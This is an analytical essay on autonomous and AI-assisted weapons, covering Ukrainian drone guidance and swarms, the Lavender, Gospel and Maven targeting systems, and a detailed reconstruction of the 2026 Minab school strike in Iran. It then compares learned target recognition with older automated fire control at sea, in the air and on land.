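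Ukraine's shortage of people is another reason to automate. The Kyiv Independent puts Russia's advantage in manpower at about three to one. If a flight takes 30 minutes, raising the success rate from 12.5% to 75% cuts the average time a pilot needs for one hit from four hours to 40 minutes. Terminal guidance already saves that much time, if the reported rates are right. Azhnyuk expects full autonomy to multiply Ukraine's FPV forces "by a factor of 100", because nobody would have to fly each drone.

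Swarms would make it even harder for one person to approve each attack. If 30 drones reach their targets within a minute, one operator has an average of 2 seconds to approve each of them. In early 2025, CSIS found only small experiments with swarms. In September 2025, the Wall Street Journal reported that Ukrainian units were using software from the company Swarmer to coordinate groups of typically three drones, which determined among themselves when each would drop its bombs. People still set the target, which they have time to do with only three drones.

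The Pentagon has added to the pressure by telling officials, in a September 2026 memorandum, to treat delays in approving counter-drone equipment as operational risks (Vincent, 2026, *Hegseth issues new directive to hasten U.S. military’s counter-drone pursuits*). It also wants a new Autonomous Warfare Command to begin operating by 1 October 2027. Officials who hold up a system to test it further now have more to justify, although neither step orders anyone to remove a human decision from a weapon.

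### Why they hesitate

A drone that searches an area for targets may attack its own side or civilians. Bondar told the Kyiv Independent that the software could distinguish a tank from a person, but that distinguishing a Russian soldier from a Ukrainian one, or a soldier from a civilian, "has not been solved". Suppose a zone contains six Russian trucks, two Ukrainian ones and two civilian ones, and the drone is equally likely to find any of them first. If it can recognise a truck but not whose it is, it has a 40% chance of attacking the wrong one. A commander can move the zone deep behind Russian lines, which removes the Ukrainian trucks but not the civilian ones.

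Fear of friendly fire therefore protects soldiers better than civilians. Russia, for example, had no troops in Zaporizhzhia for its Molniyas to hit by mistake. Ukraine has so far been more cautious about cities. The Kyiv Independent wrote that there was no chance Ukraine would soon let long-range drones select their own targets, because these drones spend so long flying over Russian civilians. An operator of the Lyutyi, a Ukrainian drone that has attacked oil refineries more than 1,000 kilometres away, described receiving a plan of 15 to 20 pages for each mission. People still largely control the drone's final approach by hand.

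Cost is another obstacle, because an attack drone destroys its own camera and computer. Adding $300 of equipment to each of a million drones would cost $300 million. Most of the video Ukraine has collected for training also comes from cheap analogue cameras, which limits what a model can learn from it. The Kyiv Independent thought it would be a long time before a computer small enough for an FPV drone could make life-or-death decisions. The computers in the Molniya wreckage weaken that argument, at least for a larger aircraft looking for something as distinctive as a propane tank, but they do not make the choice of target reliable.

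Many of the people who build and command these systems don't trust them to choose targets. Andriy Chulyk, whose company Sine Engineering makes drone guidance modules, said it was not pursuing full autonomy and noted that Tesla had spent ten years on self-driving without making a product "that a person can be sure of". Oleksandr Syrskyi, Ukraine's commander-in-chief, said that AI was used almost everywhere but could make mistakes. Azhnyuk thought full autonomy was already feasible in one-off demonstrations but saw no sign of mass deployment.

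The weapons expert McAuliffe (2026), in *Ukraine war speeding lethal race toward fully autonomous drones*, worries that battlefield incentives will completely displace human targeting decisions. Events since early 2025 give her some support. In March 2025, CSIS wrote that engagement decisions in Ukraine remained "squarely in the human domain", but by the summer of 2026 both sides were testing weapons that choose their own targets. The incentives are weaker where a mistake would kill the attacker's own troops, and by far the strongest where the target is another drone with nobody on board.

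### Who does what

The table lists each system as its users, makers or investigators describe it. "Authorises" refers to the last permission a human gives, which may come long before the attack.

| System | Finds | Identifies | Authorises | Aims | Can abort |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FPV drone with terminal guidance | Pilot | Pilot | Pilot, by locking on | Software after the lock | Pilot at most, and only while the link lasts |
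| ZIR module in a search zone, as its maker describes it | Software | Software | Whoever sets the zone | Software | Nobody without a link |
| Molniya at Zaporizhzhia | Planner chose the station, software looked for the tanks | Software | Planner, before launch | Software | Nobody |
| Kargu-2 in Libya | Disputed | Disputed | Disputed | Software | Disputed |
| Bullfrog | Software | Software, with the operator's part unclear | Operator, by the maker's 2024 account | Software | Operator, if firing needs permission |
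| SMASH rifle sight | Soldier, with software outlining targets | Soldier | Soldier, by holding the trigger | Soldier points, software times the shot | Soldier, until the shot |
| MQ-28 in its December 2025 test | Fighter crew | Fighter crew | Operator on the radar aircraft | Aircraft and missile | Operator, until launch |
| Magura boat with missiles | Operator | Operator | Operator | Operator points the boat, missile homes | Operator, until launch |

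## What happened when AI prepared targets for human approval?

The Tomahawk cruise missiles that the US Navy fired at Iran on 28 February 2026 flew to coordinates chosen beforehand, as Tomahawks have for decades. Staff used AI earlier, when compiling and ranking lists of targets. In that process, software proposes a target and a person approves it, which keeps a human in the loop for every strike.

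As with the air defence crews, approval protects people only when the approver has time and some evidence besides the proposal itself. Adding approvers does not make up for the lack of either. If three people review a target by reading the same out-of-date record, the second and third will probably miss the same error as the first.

### Lavender and the Gospel

The best-known account of human approval adding little comes from Israel's war in Gaza. In April 2024 the Israeli magazine +972 and its Hebrew partner Local Call published interviews with six anonymous intelligence officers about a system called Lavender. The officers said it used machine learning to score people in Gaza on how likely they were to belong to the armed wings of Hamas or Islamic Jihad. It relied on signs such as phone contacts and frequent changes of phone, and early in the war it marked as many as 37,000 people.

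The officers said staff checked a sample of several hundred names by hand and found the system was right about 90% of the time. Commanders then allowed its lists into general use. One officer said he spent about 20 seconds on each name, mostly to confirm that the person was a man, because the armed wings had no women. He said he had "zero added-value as a human, apart from being a stamp of approval".

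Suppose such a system marks 1,000 people and is wrong about 100 of them, ten of whom are women. The check removes the ten women, but the other 90 people marked by mistake stay on the list with an officer's approval.

The Israeli military replied that it does not use an AI system to identify terrorists or predict whether someone is a terrorist. It described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence sources, and said its directives require analysts to examine each target independently. This reply doesn't fully address the accusation, because the officers were describing what some analysts did rather than what they were required to do. But six anonymous accounts can't establish how common the 20-second check was.

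A second system, the Gospel, proposes buildings instead of people. Aviv Kochavi, a former chief of the Israeli general staff, said that it produced 100 targets a day in the 2021 fighting, whereas analysts had previously produced about 50 a year. The military said in 2023 that the Gospel recommends targets to an analyst, and that the goal is for the recommendation to match the analyst's own identification completely. A match is good evidence if the analyst starts from the raw intelligence, but much weaker evidence if they start from the recommendation.

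### What Maven does

The American system, Palantir's Maven Smart System, grew out of Project Maven's work on recognising objects in drone video, but it now handles many other kinds of data. *Iranian school was on U.S. target list*, Washington Post reporting published in The Philadelphia Inquirer, says that as planners prepared for the war with Iran, the system combined surveillance, logistics and intelligence data on one dashboard, suggested targets, ranked them by importance and supplied precise coordinates. It also helped to evaluate the results of strikes. *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) adds that it helped to choose the weapons.

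A model might first mark a truck-mounted rocket launcher as a long vehicle in a satellite image. The software matches the location to an intercepted signal, and an analyst accepts the match. The software then adds coordinates, suggests a missile and puts the entry in a queue. A building can enter the same queue without anyone looking at a new image, because it may already be in a target database. The software can process a ten-year-old description as quickly as one written that morning.

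Maven also uses language models, which produce text in response to text. The Post reported that Claude, a model made by Anthropic, partly powered the American version and processed classified information. Two people familiar with the work said that battle planning used to take weeks, and that pairing Maven with Claude let staff do it during operations. It isn't clear from the published accounts which steps Claude performed. A language model could, for example, summarise intelligence reports or draft the description of a target. If a report wrongly describes a school as a naval building, an accurate summary will repeat the error.

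Grok, a rival model from Elon Musk's xAI, also had a role. In a sworn declaration from June 2026, quoted by Just Security, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer said a government version of Grok contributed to Maven workflows that sent over 2,000 munitions to 2,000 targets within 96 hours. The declaration is better evidence than an anonymous remark, although "contributing" could cover anything from choosing targets to formatting messages.

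O'Connor (2026), in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*, reports that more than 1,000 targets were struck in the first 24 hours and 13,000 after a month. The United States had been drawing up targets in Iran for decades, a former senior defence official told the Post, and planners added hundreds more in the weeks before the attack, so Maven did not necessarily discover the targets that were struck. For many sites, it may mainly have ranked an old entry and prepared it for attack.

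Admiral Brad Cooper, who heads US Central Command (CENTCOM), which ran the campaign, said in March that "humans will always make final decisions on what to shoot". He also said that AI tools had cut work that took hours or days to seconds. Both statements can be true, but the speed he described applies to preparing a target. Checking whether a building is still what the record describes takes as long as before, unless someone automates that too.

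### How long does a review take?

The figures below are an illustration. They assume 1,000 proposed targets and one reviewer for each.

| Time per target | Total work | Reviewers needed to finish in a day, on 12-hour shifts |
|---|---|---|
| 20 seconds | 5.6 hours | 1 |
| 5 minutes | 83 hours | 7 |
| 30 minutes | 500 hours | 42 |
| 4 hours | 4,000 hours | 334 |

Checking 1,000 targets for 30 minutes each would take 500 hours, or about 21 people working for 24 hours without a break. Half an hour is enough to open a recent satellite image, compare it with the record and search for the building's name online. The lawyers and the commander then need additional time. A commander who personally approved all 1,000 targets in 24 hours, without sleeping, would have about 86 seconds for each.

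A large headquarters can find 42 people to do the checks, and it can start early because buildings do not move. Ten people working eight hours a day would finish the 500 hours of work in just over six days. The pace of the first day of a planned war is therefore a weak excuse for not checking a fixed site, though it is a better one if the order arrives late and the target list keeps growing. Three people familiar with American vetting told the Post that older targets may not have received an updated check because of the campaign's speed and scale.

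Trained people may be harder to find. Jack Shanahan, the retired general who once led Project Maven, told the Los Angeles Times that targeting had declined as a career during two decades of counterterrorism, and that by 2017 he could barely find people to do it.

Nobody has published how many of Maven's proposals people rejected. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* reports that Claude, within Maven, suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day, close to the number American forces struck. The two figures may not cover the same targets, so the similarity does not prove that reviewers approved nearly everything. A count of rejections, with the reasons, would show much better what reviewers contributed.

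### The school at Minab

One of the targets on the first day was the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school, which stood beside a naval base of Iran's Revolutionary Guard in Minab, in southern Iran. Satellite images from 2013 show the building still as part of the base. By 2016 the Iranians had fenced the school off from the base, removed watchtowers and opened three public entrances. Just Security also describes a sports field painted on the asphalt, blue and pink walls, and years of online activity by the school. An image from 1 December 2025, reproduced in Amnesty International's *Amnestys research on the airstrike on the Minab school* (2026), shows people standing in front of the building.

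The missiles hit on the morning of Saturday 28 February, a school day in Iran. Satellite imagery from about 10:30 shows no damage. The attack on Iran had already begun, and teachers were calling parents to collect their children. Abdollah Karyanipak was waiting at the front door for his two sons, aged seven and eight, who both died. He told the Post that he heard three or four large explosions.

UN investigators later counted seven detonation points across the school and the base. According to YAC News' *UN investigators conclude the US committed war crimes* (2026), they found that two munitions hit the school a short time apart. After the first exploded downstairs, children went to the floor above, where the second hit them.

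Casualty figures differ:

- The UN mission counted at least 156 civilians killed, as Opinio Juris' *The Iran IIFFM's Unconvincing War Crimes Analysis* (2026) reports. A UN News article in Global Issues' *UN fact-finding mission on Iran focuses on plight of civilians* (2026) gives more than 150 dead, including about 120 children.
- Airwars, a group that records the names and ages of civilians killed in war, documented the dead for an Associated Press investigation. Its summary, Airwars' *As the Pentagon stays quiet, AP reconstructs a US strike*, gives more than 100 schoolchildren.
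- Iranian state media gave at least 175 dead in the Post's report of March. CNN later attributed to them a figure of 168 children and 14 adults, while the Associated Press, in Gulf News' *UN-backed experts cite possible US war crimes in Iran strikes*, attributed to them 168 people in all.

The evidence that the missiles were American is strong. Weapons specialists identified Tomahawks from video of the attack, and neither Iran nor Israel has any. Officials told reporters in March that a preliminary Pentagon inquiry also pointed to the United States. President Trump at first blamed Iran, and his administration has not directly accepted responsibility.

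### How the building stayed on the list

The explanation for why American forces aimed at a school comes mostly from unnamed officials who spoke to reporters. The Decoder, citing the Los Angeles Times, reports that an intelligence analyst noticed changes at the site in 2019 and recorded them in a digital tool. The tool was not connected to the official target database, so the note never reached the commanders. Staff reviewed the building several times, but nobody updated its entry, which still described it as an Iranian naval facility.

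The database dates from the 1980s and depends heavily on people typing in changes. Its automated replacement is years late. Each entry has a reference number and an office responsible for keeping it current. A person familiar with the process told the Post that the office in this case was probably either CENTCOM's intelligence staff or the Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA). The offices themselves may also have been unsure which of them was responsible.

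The New York Times reported that the imagery behind the target was seven years old, which dates it to about 2019. Its age can't fully explain the error, because the building already looked like a school by then. A Bloomberg investigation, summarised by Erfan (2026) in *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children*, found that an image from 2018 showed painted walls, a football pitch and playground markings. An analyst who looked closely at a 2019 image could have seen much the same. It seems more likely that people relied on the label and did not study the picture.

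In *US military hasn't conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike*, Cohen reports for CNN that senior officers bypassed warnings that intelligence on possible targets in Iran was severely out of date. Two of his sources said the officers did this for "expediency", in a rush to provide targets at the start of the war. The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026) adds that the warnings were prompts to verify old intelligence again, built into the platform that staff used to develop targets.

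Someone then approved the strike, but it is not publicly known who. In American operations, a three-star general or admiral normally approves strikes after a legal review. A separate, optional step called target vetting checks whether the intelligence is accurate. CENTCOM reviewed targets before the war, but it is unclear whether this review included vetting. A former senior intelligence official told the Los Angeles Times that skipping vetting for the first day of a new campaign would be unthinkable.

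Officials have not agreed on what the intended target was. One person told the Post that the building was on the list as a factory. Another mentioned an arms depot in the same area but did not know whether the Navy had missed the depot or mistaken the school for it.

### How much was the software to blame?

Early accounts of the Iran school strike mostly cleared AI of blame. *Human Error, Not AI, Blamed in Iran School Strike* (Newser, 2026) reports that former officials and others familiar with the operation told the news site Semafor in March that the cause was human. This was plausible, since people had written the old label and failed to correct it. American forces had also made such mistakes before they had language models. Lawfare cites the 2015 attack on a medical facility in Afghanistan, which killed at least 42 people.

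Bloomberg's investigation, published in September, reported a larger role for AI. Officials involved in the Pentagon's unreleased inquiry told Bloomberg that over-reliance on AI had contributed, along with old intelligence and staff cuts. By Erfan's account, personnel used Maven to finish in minutes work that had taken hours, and some people at CENTCOM expected it to flag stale or inconsistent intelligence, but it did not do so for Minab. Bloomberg also reported that Maven had recommended the site as a target. The headline of Erfan's article goes further than these findings, which describe several failures together and which the Pentagon has not published.

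Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had cut the department's civilian-harm staff, whose job was to look for civilians, by roughly 90%, and CENTCOM's own team had shrunk from ten people to one. If that person had checked 1,000 targets in a 12-hour shift, they would have had 43 seconds for each. No civilian-harm official reviewed the Minab site.

Palantir replied that it is not responsible for the underlying data "nor identifying intelligence deficiencies", and that there was no evidence its software was at fault. If both accounts are right, some staff were relying on Maven for a check that Palantir says it was not meant to perform. That differs from the deference psychologists measure when people accept a machine's wrong answer.

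Opinio Juris' *AI-Enabled Targeting and the Structural Strain on International Humanitarian Law* (2026) argues that AI turned faulty intelligence into decisions faster and left fewer chances to verify it, even if it did not create the faulty intelligence. This is probably the best case against the software, but it is hard to test because nobody can rerun the campaign without Maven. Planners attacking the naval base might have used the same database and hit the school anyway. But if they could have prepared only 200 targets for the first day, they might have left the school off the list or had time to look at it.

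### The inquiries and the hearing

The UN mission, a group of independent experts appointed by the Human Rights Council, published its report on 17 September 2026. It concluded that the school building was "the intended point of impact" and was not hit by a stray missile. This does not mean that the people who chose the coordinates knew the building was a school. The mission found "reasonable grounds" to believe that the United States had committed the war crime of launching an indiscriminate attack. According to Anzalone (2026) in *UN Report*, the mission described the failure to identify the school as recklessness, "beyond mere negligence", and relied partly on civil society groups that thought outdated intelligence was the most likely cause.

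The mission worked without American evidence because the US government did not answer its requests. The White House and the State Department rejected its report. Some lawyers who are critical of the war also have reservations. The Opinio Juris commentary finds the report's war-crimes reasoning unconvincing, and Rona (2026), in *Parsing the UN Fact-Finding Mission's Report on U.S. Strikes in Iran*, thinks the mission could have made a more convincing case.

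The Pentagon's inquiry has produced no public findings. An officer from outside CENTCOM submitted a report to the command in April. In July a US official told CNN that the report was delayed because failures going back years needed further examination. CNN's sources also said that leaders had not ordered the third stage of the normal damage assessment, in which analysts, usually from the DIA, review all the relevant intelligence. The official replied that the inquiry was meant to replace that stage. The report was still unpublished on 23 October, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026), and does not appear to have been published since. David Petraeus, a retired general and former CENTCOM commander, said that day that he believed a human had made the final decision. He is very likely right, but that does not establish what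 the person had checked.

Congress held a hearing on the subject on 16 September, the day before the UN report appeared. The Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission's hearing notice, *Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026), lists five witnesses from human rights groups, research institutes and a university. Oliverio (2026) reports in *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* that witnesses told the commission human approval may not be enough to keep people in control of AI-enabled decisions. One of the five, Steven Feldstein of the Carnegie Endowment, later told O'Connor that armed forces use these systems mainly to generate as many valuable targets as possible, and that leaders had confused speed and scale with victory. No Pentagon official was on the witness list, so the hearing was a poor opportunity to learn what happened at Minab.

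### Software that looks for old data

The same kind of software could have helped save the school. Some targeting experts told the Los Angeles Times that automatically comparing targets with public services such as Google Maps could flag anomalies for a person to examine. The school in Minab would have been easy to flag because it had a painted playground and a long presence online. A program could also have found the analyst's 2019 note if somebody had connected the two systems.

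Suppose 20 of 1,000 listed targets have become civilian buildings. A program compares every record with recent images and public maps, and flags 18 of the 20 along with 82 targets that turn out to be valid. At half an hour per record, reviewers can check the 100 flagged records in 50 hours, instead of spending 500 hours on the full list. Two wrong targets still get through, which is too many, but a tired staff reading all 1,000 records could easily miss more.

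The ignored warnings are the main difficulty with this proposal. An alert that appears on every old record is easy to dismiss, especially if most of the records are old. A picture of a playground would make the alert harder to dismiss, but a commander in a hurry could still override it unless the system withheld the target until somebody recorded a fresh check.

After the strike, Palantir added a check similar to the one that had been missing. According to Erfan, Maven can now re-review the intelligence behind a target, look for reasons to disqualify the target and flag inconsistencies that people missed. Palantir is not known to have published test results for this feature. It would be useful to know how often it flags a problem and whether it recognises the Minab school when given the old record.

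Less is known about what CENTCOM itself changed. The Post reported that the United States brought in more analysts to vet targets during the first weeks of the war. CENTCOM has not announced whether vetting is now required or whether it has rebuilt its civilian-harm team. CNN's sources said CENTCOM had "locked down" the interviews with service members involved in the strike, so that only a handful of officers could see them. Other commanders were still choosing targets in Iran at the time, they said.

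## How does the AI case differ from earlier fire control in the air, at sea and on land?

In the attack on Minab, new software helped prepare a target for a decades-old type of cruise missile. Specialists disagree about how much difference the new software makes. Some see AI as the latest step in a kind of automation that armed forces have accepted since the Second World War. Others think learned recognition, used in new places and against new kinds of target, creates a problem that older systems mostly avoided.

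### The case for continuity

In *Principles for the Combat Employment of Weapon Systems with Autonomous Functionalities*, Robert Work (2021), a former US deputy defense secretary, counts eight decades of American experience with weapons that have autonomous functions, starting with the homing torpedo of 1943. He considers these weapons effective, reliable and safe when people start the attack. One of his examples is the CBU-105, a bomb that US forces used in the 2003 invasion of Iraq. It releases 40 small munitions over a group of armoured vehicles that the aircrew has chosen. Each munition uses its own laser and infrared sensors to find a vehicle, so nobody chooses which one it will hit.

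About 40 armed forces have used autonomous weapons since the early 1980s, Michael Horowitz says in *Autonomous Weapons 101 + Dario v Hegseth*. Horowitz, who oversaw the Pentagon office that rewrote the directive on autonomy, gives the example of a missile that homes on enemy radars. The pilot cannot recall the missile and may not know that the radar is on a school roof. He would judge an AI weapon by whether it does at least as well as existing weapons, which are already far more accurate than the bombs of the Second World War. By Work's figures for Germany, half of those bombs fell more than a kilometre from the target.

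Nathan Wood makes the philosophical version of this argument in *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction*. A bomb cannot tell a soldier from a secretary, so a commander must choose a time and place where dropping it is acceptable. Wood thinks commanders should treat an autonomous weapon the same way and ask whether it is predictable enough for a particular mission.

Wood imagines an enemy command centre with five to ten civilians inside. A bomb would kill everyone. A small armed drone would kill the soldiers and three to five of the civilians, because it sometimes mistakes a broom for a rifle or a telephone receiver for a pistol. Wood argues that if the commander is permitted to use the bomb, the drone is the better choice. That seems right if the commander knows how often the drone makes these mistakes. Wood can specify the number because his case is hypothetical, but a real commander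 would need tests from similar buildings, and Maven's results in the Philippines and Ukraine show that test results can carry over poorly to a new place.

### Was the older practice sound?

In *Meaning-less Human Control*, Bode and Watts (2021) dispute another assumption behind the argument from experience, that people controlled the older systems well. They catalogued 28 air defence systems, which at least 60 states have operated, and studied five cases in which such systems shot down airliners or friendly aircraft.

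Bode and Watts call human control "meaningless" partly because operators have too little time and understanding to deliberate. Several short-range systems can go from detecting a target to engaging it in about six seconds. They also use the word to describe a gradual change, in which each upgrade gave the machine a little more to do until operators had a small role that was still very hard to perform. Since 1987, US law has required an "affirmative human decision" before missile defences use lethal force, but Bode and Watts say nobody has defined the phrase. They cite Hawley's view that the Army can meet the requirement with little more than a "warm body" at the console.

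Bode and Watts agree that AI continues an older practice, but consider it a bad precedent. They fear that governments will come to see passive supervision as normal and extend it to other weapons. Even the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, which wants a treaty against such weapons, wrote in 2020 that Phalanx and Iron Dome seemed to remain under meaningful human control because they work within tight limits, shoot at munitions and allow a person to override them.

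The individual cases support Bode and Watts's argument better than the catalogue does. The catalogue relies on public material, including manufacturers' advertising, and Bode and Watts chose the shootdowns because something had gone wrong. A six-second response time measures how quickly the machine can act, not how long the crew had been expecting an attack or what the captain had done to keep other aircraft away.

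Deveraux (2026), in a monograph for the US Army War College, puts more weight on that earlier work. He wants the Pentagon to define human judgment across the whole engagement process instead of concentrating on what an operator can do after activating the weapon. Bode and Watts consider the moment of use decisive. The better approach depends on how quickly the surroundings change. A captain's judgment may remain good for hours on an empty ocean, but beside an airport that serves both airliners and fighters, it can be out of date when the next aircraft takes off.

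### Old and new, point by point

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) position paper *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026) makes the main argument that AI differs from earlier fire control. Like Sari, it notes that older autonomous weapons were mostly used against military targets in places without civilians, and it warns that armed forces are now loosening those limits. The table compares typical cases, with exceptions in the last column.

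| | Older automated fire control | Weapons with learned recognition | Exceptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rules | People write them | A model learns from examples | Crews often did not understand the written rules |
| Measurements | A few, such as speed and height | Thousands of pixels or many signals | Some AI weapons use the pixels only to follow a target that a person has marked |
| Targets | Missiles, aircraft, ships and radars | Also vehicles, buildings and potentially people | Torpedoes and anti-ship missiles could also kill crews |
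| Place | Around a ship, base or vehicle | Sometimes a wide area | Some older anti-ship missiles searched an area too |
| Behaviour | Fairly predictable against expected targets | Hard to predict in unfamiliar scenes | Patriot surprised its crews |
| Time to intervene | Often seconds | Often longer, if the link works | AI-aimed guns and rifle sights also act within seconds |

Predictability is the least clear of these contrasts, because a trained model can also be deterministic. CEPA, a Washington think tank, describes mines and older homing missiles as "deterministic or, in simpler terms, predictable". A trained model gives the same picture the same label every time if its parameters stay fixed and its software adds no randomness. But it is hard to predict which label it will give to a picture that nobody has tested.

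Written software can be nearly as hard to predict when there is enough of it. Patriot uses more than 3.5 million lines of code to manage an air battle. According to the British inquiry into the lost Tornado, its criteria for recognising an anti-radiation missile covered many such missiles from around the world instead of the ones Iraq was known to have. The criteria were broad enough to fit a friendly jet. The crew had about a minute to decide, and Bode and Watts argue that the crew didn't know enough to overrule the software.

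Engineers can narrow such criteria after an accident, although the narrower criteria may miss a real missile that flies a little slower than expected. A trained model has no such criteria to edit, so engineers have to retrain it or put a written limit on it.

The size of the search area is a clearer difference. After the 1991 Gulf War, the United States developed LOCAAS, a small flying weapon that would search for missile launchers and destroy anything that matched its library of targets. It could search 62 square miles (about 160 square kilometres). A CBU-105 normally covers about 460 by 150 metres, so LOCAAS could search an area roughly 2,300 times as large.

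If there were one civilian vehicle per square kilometre and both weapons mistook 1% of them for targets, LOCAAS would make an average of 1.6 such mistakes over its full search area. The CBU-105 would make one such mistake in about 1,400 drops, even without accounting for the aircrew choosing a place with enemy vehicles in it.

LOCAAS passed its tests, but the Pentagon never fielded it. Pentagon leaders feared it would hit the wrong objects, especially on longer searches over larger areas. Work reasonably cites this as evidence that the American military is careful. But the decision also weakens his argument from eight decades of experience, because the military gained little of that experience with weapons that search the land on their own. The CBU-105 attacks a group of targets that people have selected, and the submarine-hunting CAPTOR mine lay in deep water. The Tomahawk Anti-Ship Missile,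 which could search the sea for a ship, was never used in combat.

A person would have had enough time to check LOCAAS's targets, but the weapon had no data link. A link would have added cost and given the enemy something to jam. A ship's gun is connected to its operator, but the operator has only seconds to act.

Many AI-enabled weapons only aim and do not choose targets. For weapons that finish an attack within narrow limits set by people, Wood and colleagues think the main concerns are reliability and mistaken targeting. They doubt, for example, whether South Korea's Cheongeom anti-tank missile was trained sufficiently. Its recognition software learned from more than 800,000 frames, equivalent to a little over nine hours of film at cinema speed. The variety of the frames matters more than their number, but the manufacturer's figure does not show how varied they were. Still, an error in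 following a tank that a soldier has marked is a smaller problem than an error in deciding that something is a tank.

### The same recogniser in two places

A recogniser can be acceptable in one place and unacceptable in another even if it works equally well in both. Suppose it finds 95% of hostile objects and wrongly flags 1% of everything else. If it examines 50 hostile objects and 10 others at sea, it will probably flag none of the others. If it examines 50 hostile objects and 9,950 others in a city, it will flag about 48 of the hostile objects and about 100 of the others, so about two-thirds of the objects it flags will not be hostile.

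| | At sea | In the city |
|---|---|---|
| Hostile objects | 50 | 50 |
| Other objects | 10 | 9,950 |
| Correct alarms | 47.5 | 47.5 |
| False alarms | 0.1 | 99.5 |
| Share of alarms that are right | 99.8% | 32% |

The general formula is

share of alarms that are right = correct alarms ÷ (correct alarms + false-alarm rate × number of other objects).

Two out of three alarms in the city are wrong because there are so many harmless objects there. For 99.8% of alarms to be correct, the recogniser could wrongly flag only about one harmless object in 100,000. To be 95% confident that it was that good, testers would need to run it on about 300,000 independent images without an error.

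Assuming equal performance is also optimistic, because a city contains more things that resemble a target and more walls and trees that hide part of a real one. If the false-alarm rate there rises from 1% to 3%, only 14% of the alarms are correct.

A figure of 32% would be terrible for a weapon that attacks everything it flags, but the same recogniser could be very useful to an analyst searching the same city, because it reduces 10,000 objects to 147. At two minutes each, the analyst could check those 147 in about five hours, compared with 333 hours for all 10,000. The analyst would still miss the two or three hostile objects that the recogniser failed to flag.

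The consequences of mistakes and delays also matter. A ship's crew may die if they wait too long to fire at a missile, whereas firing at a harmless drone wastes ammunition. When a drone flags a minibus in a city, there is usually time to look again, and attacking the minibus by mistake could kill a family.

### In the air

UNIDIR's *Field Manual* (2026) groups its scenarios for autonomous weapons by air, land and sea. This is convenient, but the number of harmless objects can vary as much within one of these domains as between them.

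The air looks like the easiest case because aircraft stand out against the sky, are usually few, and many transmit some form of identification. But Wood is too optimistic in writing that military aircraft fly far faster than airliners and carry IFF, so a weapon need not make a difficult judgment. A fighter can fly as slowly as an airliner, and crews relying on IFF made mistakes on both the Vincennes and the Gettysburg.

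The sky can also be crowded with aircraft that are not targets. Over Iraq in 2003, Patriot faced many coalition flights and few enemy missiles, so its situation was more like the city in the example than the open sea. Civilian flights near a war create the same problem. A Buk missile system shot down Malaysia Airlines Flight 17 over eastern Ukraine in 2014, and a Tor system shot down Ukraine International Airlines Flight 752 over Tehran in 2020.

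AI might make such accidents less likely. Work thinks that better software for combining data might have saved the airliner that the Vincennes shot down, because it could have alerted the crew that the plane they took for a diving fighter was climbing.

Extra sensors can help people as well as software. Bode and Watts quote the maker of Crotale, a short-range air defence system, on why an infrared camera is useful. Radar shows an operator only that something is there, while the camera can show whether it is a dangerous aircraft or a toy drone. The maker has a product to sell, but the point is sound. Adding measurements need not make a system harder to understand if one of them is a picture the operator can read.

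### At sea

A destroyer in mid-ocean may have only its own escorts and the enemy around it. Large merchant ships normally broadcast their identity and position by radio, and Wood argues that nobody could reasonably mistake a civilian ship for a warship. That is largely true when a camera shows the destroyer clearly, but a radar that receives only a strong echo may not distinguish it from a cargo ship.

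Learned recognition could therefore make some anti-ship weapons safer. An older missile might attack the first large echo it found, whereas one with a model trained on the shapes of ships could reject a tanker. But crews can switch off their identity broadcasts or transmit false ones, and an enemy can put weapons on a merchant ship, so recognizing a ship's shape would not show who was using the ship.

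There are more harmless vessels close to shore, and many are too small to carry identification equipment. Submarines are still the easiest target to separate from civilian traffic. Even so, CAPTOR's safety came mostly from where it was laid and how its use was planned, and better target recognition would have added little.

### On land

Ray Ramos, who led a platoon of US Army Rangers in Afghanistan, would keep the decision with people in ground combat. In *We Shot the Wrong People*, Ramos (2026) accepts that autonomous weapons may work at high altitude, on the open ocean and in structured airspace. But a city street at war has rubble, burned-out vehicles, civilians who move unpredictably and enemies who hide among them. A child crouching by the road might be playing, hiding, hurt or planting a bomb. Soldiers infer which from the surrounding scene, and Ramos thinks more data and computing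 power will not give a machine that judgment.

Ramos's experience supports only part of this argument. In August 2009, 20 hours into a firefight in the mountains, radio intercepts indicated that enemy fighters were closing in on his platoon. His snipers reported movement and his machine-gun team confirmed it. Ramos authorised them to fire, but they hit the wrong place and wounded two Rangers. The three reports may not have been independent, since everyone was expecting the enemy. A machine that simply added the reports together would probably have recommended firing too.

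Ramos acknowledges that software might have changed the outcome by combining sensor data and pointing out contradictions. He wants software to inform the decision, not make it. The incident is good evidence for having software give such warnings, but it only weakly supports the claim that people judge better than machines.

Wood thinks conditions on land vary more than such arguments imply. In a war between regular armies, a weapon that attacks only tanks has a fairly simple recognition task, provided the commander knows whether bulldozers or farm machines are nearby. A stretch of front line that civilians left long ago may have fewer harmless vehicles than a busy strait has harmless ships. But farmers return, ambulances arrive, and either army may be using civilian vans.

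People are harder to classify than vehicles because their status can change in a second, as when a soldier drops a rifle and raises both hands. The ICRC (2026) warned in August that autonomous weapons used against people would endanger wounded, sick and surrendering soldiers. Wood replies that soldiers who surrender have to show it clearly, and that machines can recognise raised hands or a white flag. That requires a camera with enough resolution. In the drone video described earlier, each pixel covered 9 centimetres, so a raised arm would be about one pixel wide.

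Fighters without uniforms are even harder to identify. Wood proposes treating everyone as a civilian until they visibly take part in the fighting, for example by aiming a weapon at soldiers. A drone could follow this rule more strictly than a frightened soldier, since nobody dies if it waits and is shot down. The drone would miss many fighters, as Wood recognises, because a lookout with a telephone or a person carrying supplies may look like anyone else. A commander whose troops were under attack might be tempted to loosen the rule.

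Human soldiers also make these mistakes. Heller (2023), a legal scholar, argues that critics compare autonomous weapons with an ideal soldier who sees accurately and stays calm, while real soldiers are biased, frightened and tired. He thinks machines will eventually follow the laws of war better than people do. Work cites an analysis of Afghanistan in which misidentification caused about half of the civilian casualties inflicted by US forces, and people made most of those errors.

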